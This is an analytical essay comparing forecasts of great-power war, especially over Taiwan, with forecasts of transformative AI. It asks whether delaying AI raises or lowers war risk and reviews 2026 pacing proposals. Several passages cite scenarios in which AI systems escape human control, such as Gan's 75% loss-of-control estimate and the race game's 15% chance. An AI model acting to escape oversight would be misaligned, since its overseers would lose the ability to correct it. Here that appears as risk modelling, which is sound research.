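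However, the 12% is probably too low by the authors' own reasoning. Part of their 40% comes from the danger created by AGI's approach, which a shorter wait wouldn't remove. Their starting figures of 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war combine to between 30% and 37%, depending on how much the two overlap. If the rest of the 40% is a one-off risk from AGI's approach, the chance of a severe war within five years is between 15% and 22%.

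### Whether war is a separate hurdle

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating the avoidance of war as a separate requirement for AGI and multiplying by its probability. A war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build by 2043, but not impossible. He thought forecasters should count such setbacks as part of the difficulty of the whole project, since AGI can still arrive on time if some things go wrong.

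Sanders replied that the 70% was the chance of avoiding a war bad enough to delay AGI past 2043, not the chance of avoiding war altogether. He suggested that he and Christiano differed mainly because he expected AGI to arrive only shortly before 2043, if it arrived by then at all. Christiano then interpreted the 70% as a multiplier to apply to one's AGI forecast after thinking about war. Sanders agreed, but still preferred to estimate the effect of war separately because including it in the other steps would hide it.

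The reply makes the calculation coherent, but it means that the 70% can't be reused with another timeline. As the table shows, a war that delayed AGI by five years would make it miss the deadline if AGI were otherwise due at the end of 2041, but not if it were due in 2028.

Like the reader who thought a war might speed AI up, Christiano also objected that the list counted only setbacks. This complaint is harder to answer. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested three events that could offset the setbacks, including an international race to AGI, and gave each a 5% chance of doing so. That raised the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Even if a race were the only such event and had just a 1% chance of offsetting the setbacks, the forecast would more than triple, to about 1.4%. Sanders agreed that including these possibilities was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

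Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's overall estimate of 0.4% now looks far too low. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, a standard similar to theirs. Even the more cautious experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though their definition left out physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI and robots to do nearly all valuable work on a large scale and at human-level cost, but this demanding definition can't explain why the AI Impacts figure is more than a hundred times higher.

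"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" would have forecast about 0.6% even without its war step, so war had little to do with its mistake. The low probabilities it gave to cheap computing and fast learning mattered much more, as did the decision to multiply ten estimates together. Its analysis of war has therefore held up better than its analysis of AI, although most of the war analysis concerns Taiwan.

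### Catastrophes on three timelines

Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle the transition to advanced AI, published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* in January 2026. The note is a rare attempt to estimate how the danger changes with AI's arrival date. It compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, to help people working on AI risks decide which of these worlds they can do most to improve.

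The two authors, whom the note identifies as Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of avoiding a catastrophe other than an AI takeover.

| Automated AI research arrives by the end of | Mia: chance of avoiding catastrophe | Will: chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 2035 | 96% | 97% |
| 2045 | 95% | 95.5% |

Both authors think a longer wait for transformative AI is more dangerous. Moving its arrival from 2027 to 2045 raises Mia's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 5%, and Will's from 1.5% to 4.5%.

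These figures do not directly measure the chance of a great-power war. They cover the next century or so, including the years after AI arrives, and they include bioweapons as well as war. They count only disasters that cause human extinction or disrupt civilisation badly enough to make the distant future worse. A two-month war over Taiwan that killed 20,000 soldiers would probably not count.

Some wars with lasting effects also wouldn't count. The authors assume that no group of fewer than 20 people has ended up controlling nearly all the world's resources, and they estimate that danger separately. If a government won a war and its leaders then took permanent control of the world, the outcome would count as extreme concentration of power, not as one of these catastrophes.

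Mia calls the numbers "illegible guesses", meaning that they come from weighing several considerations without a calculation that others could check. Will thinks a longer wait raises the chance of catastrophe because the world spends more time in a dangerous period. He also says the estimate makes little difference to the note's overall result. Moving the timeline from 2027 to 2045 lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only two or three percentage points, while Mia's estimate of the chance that society avoids serious mistakes in forming and reconciling its values falls from 50% to 40%.

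Clare's estimates allow a rough check on how much of the increase war could explain. Clare put the chance of a great-power war by 2100 at 45%, and the chance of one that seriously damages humanity's long-term future at no more than 2%, so at most about one war in 22 would do such damage. If the chance of war is 1% a year, an illustrative figure, waiting until 2045 instead of 2027 adds about 16 points to the chance of war and at most 0.7 points to the chance of lasting damage. Mia's figure rises by two points and Will's by three. Unless they expect wars to be more frequent or more damaging than Clare does, most of the increase must come from bioweapons.

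### Why both fast and slow progress might be safer

Mia suggests that the risk of war may be highest when AI progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If AI improved suddenly enough, one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals realized they might want to fight. If AI improved very slowly, governments would have time to negotiate treaties. At a pace between these, rivals might have time to attack but not to reach an agreement.

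This is consistent with Powell's model of preventive war. But Mia's argument concerns the speed of progress once AI starts doing AI research, not the number of years before that. The two may be related, since Forethought expects slower progress on longer timelines, partly because whatever delays AGI should also make later improvements harder.

Both extremes may be unsafe. Intelligence agencies might detect a sudden breakthrough early. If progress is slow, governments may use the extra time to arm themselves instead of negotiating. Kreps's warning about a long period of uncertainty (in Kreps and colleagues) also applies here.

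The middle timeline may not carry the highest total risk of war, even if AI's approach adds the most risk at a middle speed. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary rivalry creates a 1% yearly risk of war from the end of 2026, and that AI's approach adds a one-off risk of 1% if automated research arrives in 2027, 5% if it arrives in 2035 and 2% if it arrives in 2045. The total chance of war first would be 2% for 2027, 13% for 2035 and 19% for 2045. The 2035 date would be the most dangerous only if its one-off risk exceeded 11%, because a 2045 arrival leaves ten more years for a war to start. That may be why neither author gave 2035 the worst figure.

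A long wait might also reduce the motive for attack. Will puts the chance that any country gains a decisive strategic advantage at 90% if automated research arrives in 2027, 75% in 2035 and 60% in 2045. If governments agreed, they would have less reason to fight over a late breakthrough than an early one. But Will also expects the United States to lose its lead, and its chance of winning the race to fall from 95% to 50%. By 2045, both China and the United States might have reason to fear losing, whereas in 2027 mainly China would.

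### Forecasts that leave war out or already include it

To combine a war forecast with an AI forecast, forecasters need to know what the war forecast assumes about AI and what the AI forecast assumes about war. The forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey exclude the effects of war because they are conditional on science continuing undisrupted.

About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters estimated that AGI would arrive in April 2033, according to a February 2026 copy of the question held by Longterm Wiki. The page lists a war between China and Taiwan among the factors that could affect the date, so at least some of the forecasters have presumably allowed for such a war.

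Using such a forecast slightly overstates the chance that war comes first. If AGI would take seven years without a war and each war delayed it by six years, the error would be about two percentage points at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2.6% yearly risk of war, and less than half a point at a 1% yearly risk.

Forecasts of war can include AI in the same way. On its question about a world war before 2050, Metaculus lists the prospect of AGI or superintelligence arriving soon among the top factors that make war more likely, so the 22% forecast may already include some risk of war provoked by AI. Adding a separate allowance for panic over AI could count that risk twice. The same problem applies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40%, which they deliberately raised to account for AI.

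Readers can also mistake a scenario's vivid date for a median forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, its team considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but it was not their median forecast. The two can be years apart. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in the first year and a 10% chance that it arrives in each of the next eight. The first year is the most likely, but the median wait is four years. If the risk of war is 1% a year, the chance that war comes before AI is 1% using the most likely year, 3.9% using the median and 4.5% using the whole distribution.

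### World war by five years after AGI

Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* comes closer to combining the two events, because its deadline depends on when AGI arrives. In December 2024, 37 forecasters gave a median answer of 10% and a range of 3% to 20%. Metaculus also reports a mean, which was 13.5% in another copy of the page from late 2024, when there were 36 forecasters, so a few people must have given much higher answers. By late 2025 the forecast had fallen to 8%.

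The chance of a world war before AGI should be lower than 8%, since that figure also covers the five years after AGI, but the forecast doesn't show how much lower.

The 8% is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' other forecasts. A 22% chance of a world war before 2050 implies a risk of roughly 1.1% a year. If AGI arrived in early 2033, the period from late 2025 until five years after AGI would last about twelve years. At that yearly risk, the chance of a world war over the whole period would be about 12%, with about 7% falling in the seven years before AGI. The 8% therefore leaves almost no additional risk for the five years after AGI, when many researchers expect the danger to be greatest.

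The people who forecast an 8% chance may have expected AGI sooner. The same yearly risk would add up to 8% if AGI arrived in late 2028. They may also have thought that AGI would make the world safer, or defined a world war more strictly than the 2050 question, which required 10 million deaths. With only about 60 forecasters, the difference could also be due entirely to who chose to answer.

The closing date could also affect the answers. In the same series, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024) closes on 1 January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the start of 2031 for five years to have passed by then. A forecaster who takes that date literally will think about a shorter wait for AGI than someone who expects it in 2033.

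The forecasts for deterrence and world war are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. If a quarter of those cases led to a world war, they alone would account for a 7.5% chance of one. Forecasters who accept both this 30% and the 8% chance of world war must therefore think that the end of deterrence would seldom lead to a world war so soon. That is possible, because a country able to disarm its rivals might not have to fight them. But the 8% is then less reassuring than it looks, since the rivals could still have surrendered under threat.

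Other questions in a July 2026 list from Metaculus give indirect evidence:

- Forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, but the low end of their range was 3.4%, close to ordinary growth. AGI as they understand it might therefore not have transformed the economy even by then, and a war five years after AGI could still come before transformative AI on the rough definition.
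- They gave an 11% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a government project. A great-power war would make such a project more likely, so this suggests that few of them expect a wartime crash programme to build the first AGI.

Neither question asks about war, and fewer than 100 people answered each, so they are weak evidence about the order of events.

### How beliefs about the date could change leaders' choices

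The danger that AI provokes a war depends partly on how close leaders think AGI is. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which players deal with an AI race between the two countries. RAND designed the game to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, how beliefs about AI's timeline affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

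RAND describes its findings from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater doesn't provide a probability of war. Breakwater would be most informative if researchers played the same scenario many times and changed only when players expected AGI. If players attacked in three of ten games when they expected AGI in two years, and in one of ten when they expected it in ten years, the difference could easily be luck. A larger difference would show that the expected date affects players' decisions, though not that national leaders would behave the same way.

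RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a mathematical model to show one way the approach of AGI could change countries' behaviour. In the model, two countries first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries. In each later period until AGI arrives, each country can respect an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of punishment discourages cheating at first, but it does so less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time is left to punish anyone.

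A simpler example, which isn't RAND's, shows the effect. Suppose a country gains 6 points by cheating secretly. Its rival has a 50% chance of detecting the cheating immediately and can then impose penalties worth 2 points a year until AGI arrives. With ten years left, the expected penalty is 10 points, so the country is better off not cheating. With three years left, the expected penalty falls to 3 points, which is less than the gain. The country is better off cheating whenever it expects AGI in less than six years.

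RAND's model also includes forces that could discourage cheating until the end. A country might fear that rushing a system would cause a disaster it couldn't escape, or the two sides might agree on consequences that would continue after AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding the dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. These models show which assumptions lead to conflict or restraint, but they don't estimate how likely those assumptions are or how often cheating would lead to war.

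A forecaster who moves AI's expected arrival from 2040 to 2029 should remove eleven years of ordinary war risk, but raise the risk in the remaining years if governments also now expect AI sooner.

### What a joint forecast would ask

A joint forecast would ask the same people about both events, with the same definitions throughout. War could mean at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year in direct fighting between great powers. Transformative AI would need a test that an AI system could pass on a particular date. The main questions would be:

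- If no great-power war happens first, when will transformative AI arrive?
- For each possible arrival date, how likely is a great-power war before then?
- Which will happen first, or will neither have happened by 2100?
- If war comes first, how many years will it add to or subtract from the wait for AI?
- If war comes first, how likely is it that fear of a rival's AI was a major cause?

Asking forecasters for the result both directly and in parts would expose mistakes. Here is how one person might answer the first two questions, using invented numbers.

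| When AI would arrive without a war | Probability | Chance of war before then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 4% | 2.0 points |
| 2035 | 30% | 12% | 3.6 points |
| 2050 | 20% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| All cases | 100% | | 10.6% |

If the same person then gave a 20% chance that war would come first, at least one answer would have to change. They might have underestimated the chance of a very long wait, or overlooked wars that AI itself could provoke.

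Asking about war separately for each AI arrival date also accounts for any connection between the two events. Suppose the world is equally likely to become hostile, with a 2% yearly risk of war, or stay calmer, with a 0.5% risk. AI takes 20 years to arrive in one case and 10 in the other. If hostility slows AI down, perhaps through trade restrictions, the chance that war comes first is 19%. If hostility speeds AI up, perhaps through military spending, the chance is 14%. If hostility has no connection to when AI arrives, it is 16%. Separate forecasts of war and AI could be identical in all three cases, so they aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

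The question about motives would be hardest to settle, because governments may hide their reasons. *AI Warning Signs* covers aggression over a country's "real or supposed" AI advances, which sensibly includes wars started by a false alarm. However, it counts only attackers who state their motive. A panel of historians could judge the motive later, though the most useful records might stay secret for decades.

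It may be many years before anyone can score the full forecast, so forecasters would also need questions that resolve sooner. They could estimate the chance of a deadly clash between the United States and China in 2029 or 2030, first assuming that AI has automated AI research by the end of 2028 and then assuming that it hasn't. A much higher estimate in the first case would suggest that forecasters expect AI to make war more likely. It wouldn't prove this, because they might think the same hostility could both lead to a clash and make the two governments spend more on AI.

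## Whether slowing AI down would make war more likely

Transformative AI could take a long time because it is hard to build or because people decide to slow it down. Nearly all the forecasts that link a longer wait to a higher chance of war assume that AI is hard to build, in which case rival governments carry on as before. A deliberate delay requires a treaty, a law or a company's own decision, and any of these could change how the great powers treat each other.

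In the invented example below, transformative AI would arrive in five years without a delay, and the annual risk of great-power war is 1%.

| What happens | Wait | Annual risk of war | Chance war comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5 years | 1% | 4.9% |
| AI turns out slightly harder to build | 5.5 years | 1% | 5.4% |
| Rivals agree to a delay, and tension falls | 5.5 years | 0.8% | 4.3% |
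| One country delays alone, and tension rises | 5.5 years | 1.2% | 6.4% |

A six-month delay adds half a percentage point to the chance of a great-power war before transformative AI. Raising or lowering the annual risk of war by a fifth changes that chance by about twice as much. An agreement that cut the annual risk by 9% would offset the delay.

An agreement to slow AI down might make war less likely, since each side would have less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other. But a badly verified agreement could be more dangerous than none, because it could cause new disputes. If American inspectors accused China of hiding a data centre, Washington might conclude that China was secretly preparing the breakthrough the agreement was supposed to prevent.

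The effect of a one-sided delay is harder to predict. If the United States slowed down alone, China would have less reason to start a preventive war. But as China caught up, American leaders might start to fear a Chinese breakthrough. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the second effect is larger, but nobody has measured either.

### The argument that delay is dangerous

The most formal argument against slowing technology down comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, and the total depends on how long the world spends at each level:

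cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. If the world moves through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast, it faces half as much total risk there. If it stops there, the yearly risk continues until a catastrophe becomes almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

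Faster progress helps in this model only if the world eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, because richer societies should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. In one of their examples, the risk is 0.1% a year and technology grows by 2% a year. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and could easily be high.

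The argument assumes that existing technology is already dangerous. That is reasonable for great-power war, because pausing AI wouldn't remove nuclear weapons or settle the dispute over Taiwan. But the main result applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. Delaying the most advanced AI would let other research continue, so the world might have better vaccines and ways of checking treaties by the time that AI arrived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on their own schedule and speeding up dangerous technology reduces the chance of survival to zero.

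Their reason for expecting a safer future is also less convincing for war, because a wealthy country can afford more missiles as well as more safety. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a less definite answer about transition risk, the danger from introducing new technology. They make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total by about 41%, unless governments respond with stricter safety policies. The risk that AI provokes a war probably has a ζ above 1, since a sudden shift in power is harder to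 bargain over than a gradual one. Slowing AI down could then reduce this part of the risk, even though it adds years of ordinary rivalry.

### Waiting when people are already dying

Nick Bostrom also favours a fairly quick arrival, but for a different reason. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live, which works out to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. He also assumes that superintelligence will either kill everyone or improve medicine so much that life expectancy rises to 1,400 years.

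On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, provided the chance of disaster is below 97%. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces that chance. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if it falls by half each year. If the risk starts at 1%, launching at once is nearly always best.

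War hardly affects these results, because the background risk of death in Bostrom's model comes mostly from ageing and disease. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. This would raise the yearly chance of dying from 2.5% to 2.51%. If superintelligence ended the danger of war, adding this risk to the model would shorten the eight-month delay by less than two weeks.

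The same is true if we count deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. A 0.5% chance of a war that kills 80 million people adds 400,000 expected deaths. Bostrom's model is therefore a strong argument against delay only for someone who expects superintelligence to bring cures quickly. For someone who doubts this, the expected deaths from war are far too few to make the argument strong.

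Bostrom leaves out the interests of future generations, and including them could reverse the result. In earlier work, he found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile from their point of view if it made extinction less likely.

For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Moving quickly would leave less time for ordinary rivalry to cause a war, and the pause would let researchers test the actual system that worried them. But rivals would have the most reason to be afraid during the pause, because one country would have a working system and the others would know that it might soon be used. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

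### Whether AI would make later years safer

A delay that doesn't change the annual risk always makes war before AI more likely. It makes war more likely overall only if the years before AI are more dangerous than the years after it. The next table compares a ten-year wait with a twenty-year one, assuming a 1% annual risk before AI arrives.

| Annual risk after AI arrives | Chance of war within 30 years if AI takes 10 years | Chance if AI takes 20 years |
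|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 2% | 39.3% | 33.0% |

Bostrom thinks well-behaved superintelligence could help countries avoid war, which would fit the first row. The third row fits the RAND finding that a country is most likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI. If that danger lasted for years, delaying AI would make war less likely over the thirty years, even though it left more time for war to start before AI arrived.

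A war before transformative AI could still be worse than one after it if the war damaged the institutions that would otherwise make AI safe. But people who oppose delay because it adds years of war risk before AI need some reason to expect those years to be more dangerous than the years with AI that they would replace.

### What people could do with the extra time

Supporters of delay mainly want time to make AI safe. How much safety they would gain depends on how quickly research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), slowing down adds months of danger from existing systems but doesn't reduce the danger of each step to a more capable one, so a delay is worthwhile only if it produces safety research.

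Gan's main scenario covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. A company can reduce that risk to 8% by putting more of its computing power into safety first, with a delay of at most a year.

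Both percentages come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they don't show that a year would help this much. Gan also wants the risk to stay below roughly 1% a month. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both that limit and the one-year deadline.

The deadline exists because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Gan doesn't model what the rival would do in the meantime, so the calculation leaves out the effect on war. An agreement with the rival could allow a longer delay. Governments would also have time to set up checks on each other, and Gan points out that computing power is practical to check because it is detectable and outsiders can monitor its use.

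### When a pause would serve both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to test the common belief that a pause is impossible because each country would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause while making the technology as safe as possible. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be a disaster for both countries. There is no such danger if a pausing country wins.

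The game has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause, because each fears losing control more than it fears losing the race.
- **Preemption:** both countries race, because each cares more about the other's possible victory.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
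- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races.

The result depends largely on C, which is how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If C is 5, a country considers losing control five times as bad as winning safely is good. When its rival is pausing, a country should also pause if:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

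When its rival is racing, it should still pause if:

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

In these formulas, W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The chance that a racing winner avoids disaster is s, which is 85%. If both countries make the same choice, the rival's chance of winning is q. B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps against a country that pauses, where σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

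The values of C in the next table come from these formulas, with a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| World | C if the countries are level | C if the leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

If governments consider losing control of AI about as bad as victory is good, they will race whether or not one of them has a clear lead. If they consider it five times as bad, both will pause when one has a clear lead, but two evenly matched countries will pause only if they trust each other. A country that delayed alone and gave up most of its lead could therefore make a later agreement harder to reach.

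Sharing the benefits would make a joint pause easier to sustain. If sharing lowers W from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched countries can sustain a pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. But the winner would have to promise credibly to share, which is the commitment problem again.

The game provides little direct evidence about war, because neither country can attack the other. Adding war could make a pause more or less attractive. If racing made war more likely, both countries would have another reason to pause. But an unrelated war could also start during the pause, a risk the game leaves out because it treats delay as harmless. Each country also makes only one choice in the game, whereas a real agreement would have to survive changes of government. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election every four years may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest.

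They think that a pause has limited prospects for now, but that governments are taking the danger more seriously. As evidence, they cite expert warnings, American opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. This is weak evidence about the two governments that matter most, because a leader can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think that falling behind in AI would be worse.

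### How much safety a delay has to buy

We can compare the costs and benefits of a delay by asking how much it would have to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe to make up for the added risk of war. The break-even point is:

reduction in AI risk = h × D × k

Here h is the annual risk of great-power war, D is the length of the delay in years, and k is how bad an average war would be compared with an AI catastrophe. At an illustrative 1% a year, a six-month delay adds about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of war. The following table shows how much the delay would have to reduce AI risk to offset this increase.

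| How bad wars are compared with an AI catastrophe | k | Reduction needed | As a share of a 10% AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every war is equally bad | 1 | 0.5 points | 5% |
| One war in 22 is equally bad, and the rest don't count | 0.045 | 0.023 points | 0.23% |
| Only deaths count, and a war kills 1% of humanity | 0.01 | 0.005 points | 0.05% |

The first row greatly overstates the harm from war, since most great-power wars would kill a small fraction of humanity and leave the survivors able to rebuild. The second row uses the upper end of Clare's estimates, which imply that at most one great-power war in 22 would seriously damage humanity's long-term future. With that estimate, six more months of safety work would only have to reduce a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe to 9.977% to offset the added risk from war.

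Once other dangers are counted, a delay must reduce AI risk slightly more to be worthwhile. Forethought's estimates, which include bioweapons, imply that six months adds between 0.06 and 0.08 percentage points to the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster. A delay that heightened tension would also need to reduce AI risk by more. In the first table of this section, the one-sided delay raised the chance of war by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, so with the second row's value of k, it would need to reduce AI risk by about 0.07 points.

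These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a year's delay could reduce the chance of catastrophe by 67 percentage points while adding about one point to the chance of war. But suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and expects six months of safety research to remove a hundredth of it. That person should oppose a six-month delay, because it would reduce AI risk by only 0.01 points, less than the 0.023 needed. The decision depends much more on how dangerous AI is, and how much safety research helps, than on whether the annual risk of war is 1% or 2%.

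### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 called for slowing AI down, but they would cause very different delays. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter said society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). An option to delay doesn't add war risk until somebody uses it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that companies and governments need to prepare in advance, because otherwise they may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

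In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to help build better ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

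These numbers don't directly measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued. A 14-day waiting period would have more effect if the company kept it up, because it would apply each time a better model became available to speed up research.

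The next table converts these delays into added war risk, assuming a 1% chance of war each year. For the waiting periods, it uses the estimated delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last column assumes that one war in 22 is as bad as an AI catastrophe.

| Measure | Median delay | Added chance of war | Reduction in AI risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 0.005–0.008 points | Less than 0.0004 points |
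| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 0.08 points | 0.003 points |
| 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.3–0.4 points | 0.01–0.02 points |

Anthropic's training delay adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of war. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Some were probably trivial, but even a tiny improvement in safety would justify two or three more days in which war could break out.

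The longer waiting period would have a larger effect on the balance of power. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest competitor. A law that delayed only American companies by 3.5 to 5 months could use up much of that lead. The United States would probably stay ahead, since the same group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up even if the leader stopped completely. In a closer race, China would have less reason to fear being left behind, but both countries would be more tempted to cut corners.

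Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He believes making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Semafor's *View* describes the plan as a temporary pause on frontier research by the United States and China, with elaborate measures to stop countries cheating. It also compares the sudden cooperation between world leaders to a fairy tale.

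A delay to 2040 would leave much more time for a war to start before superintelligence arrives. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, and the plan postponed it to the end of 2040. If the risk of war stayed at 1% a year, the chance that war came first would rise from 2% to 13%. To prevent any increase, the agreement would have to cut the annual risk to 0.14%, a far larger reduction than arms-control treaties could be expected to achieve.

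The plan compares better if rushing to superintelligence would create a one-off 5% risk of war. If the agreement removed that risk, it would only have to halve the annual risk of war, to about 0.5%. Even if the agreement didn't reduce the risk of war at all, it would have to reduce AI risk by only about 0.5 points to offset the added 11 points of war risk, assuming one war in 22 is as bad as an AI catastrophe. Somebody who accepts the 75% in Gan's scenario would readily accept that trade.

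Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause immediately and try to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, while looking for ways to slow China down. This fallback could be the most dangerous part of his proposal, depending on how China was slowed. Tighter limits on chip exports would add to an existing dispute, but sabotaging Chinese data centres could start the war that a negotiated delay might have prevented.
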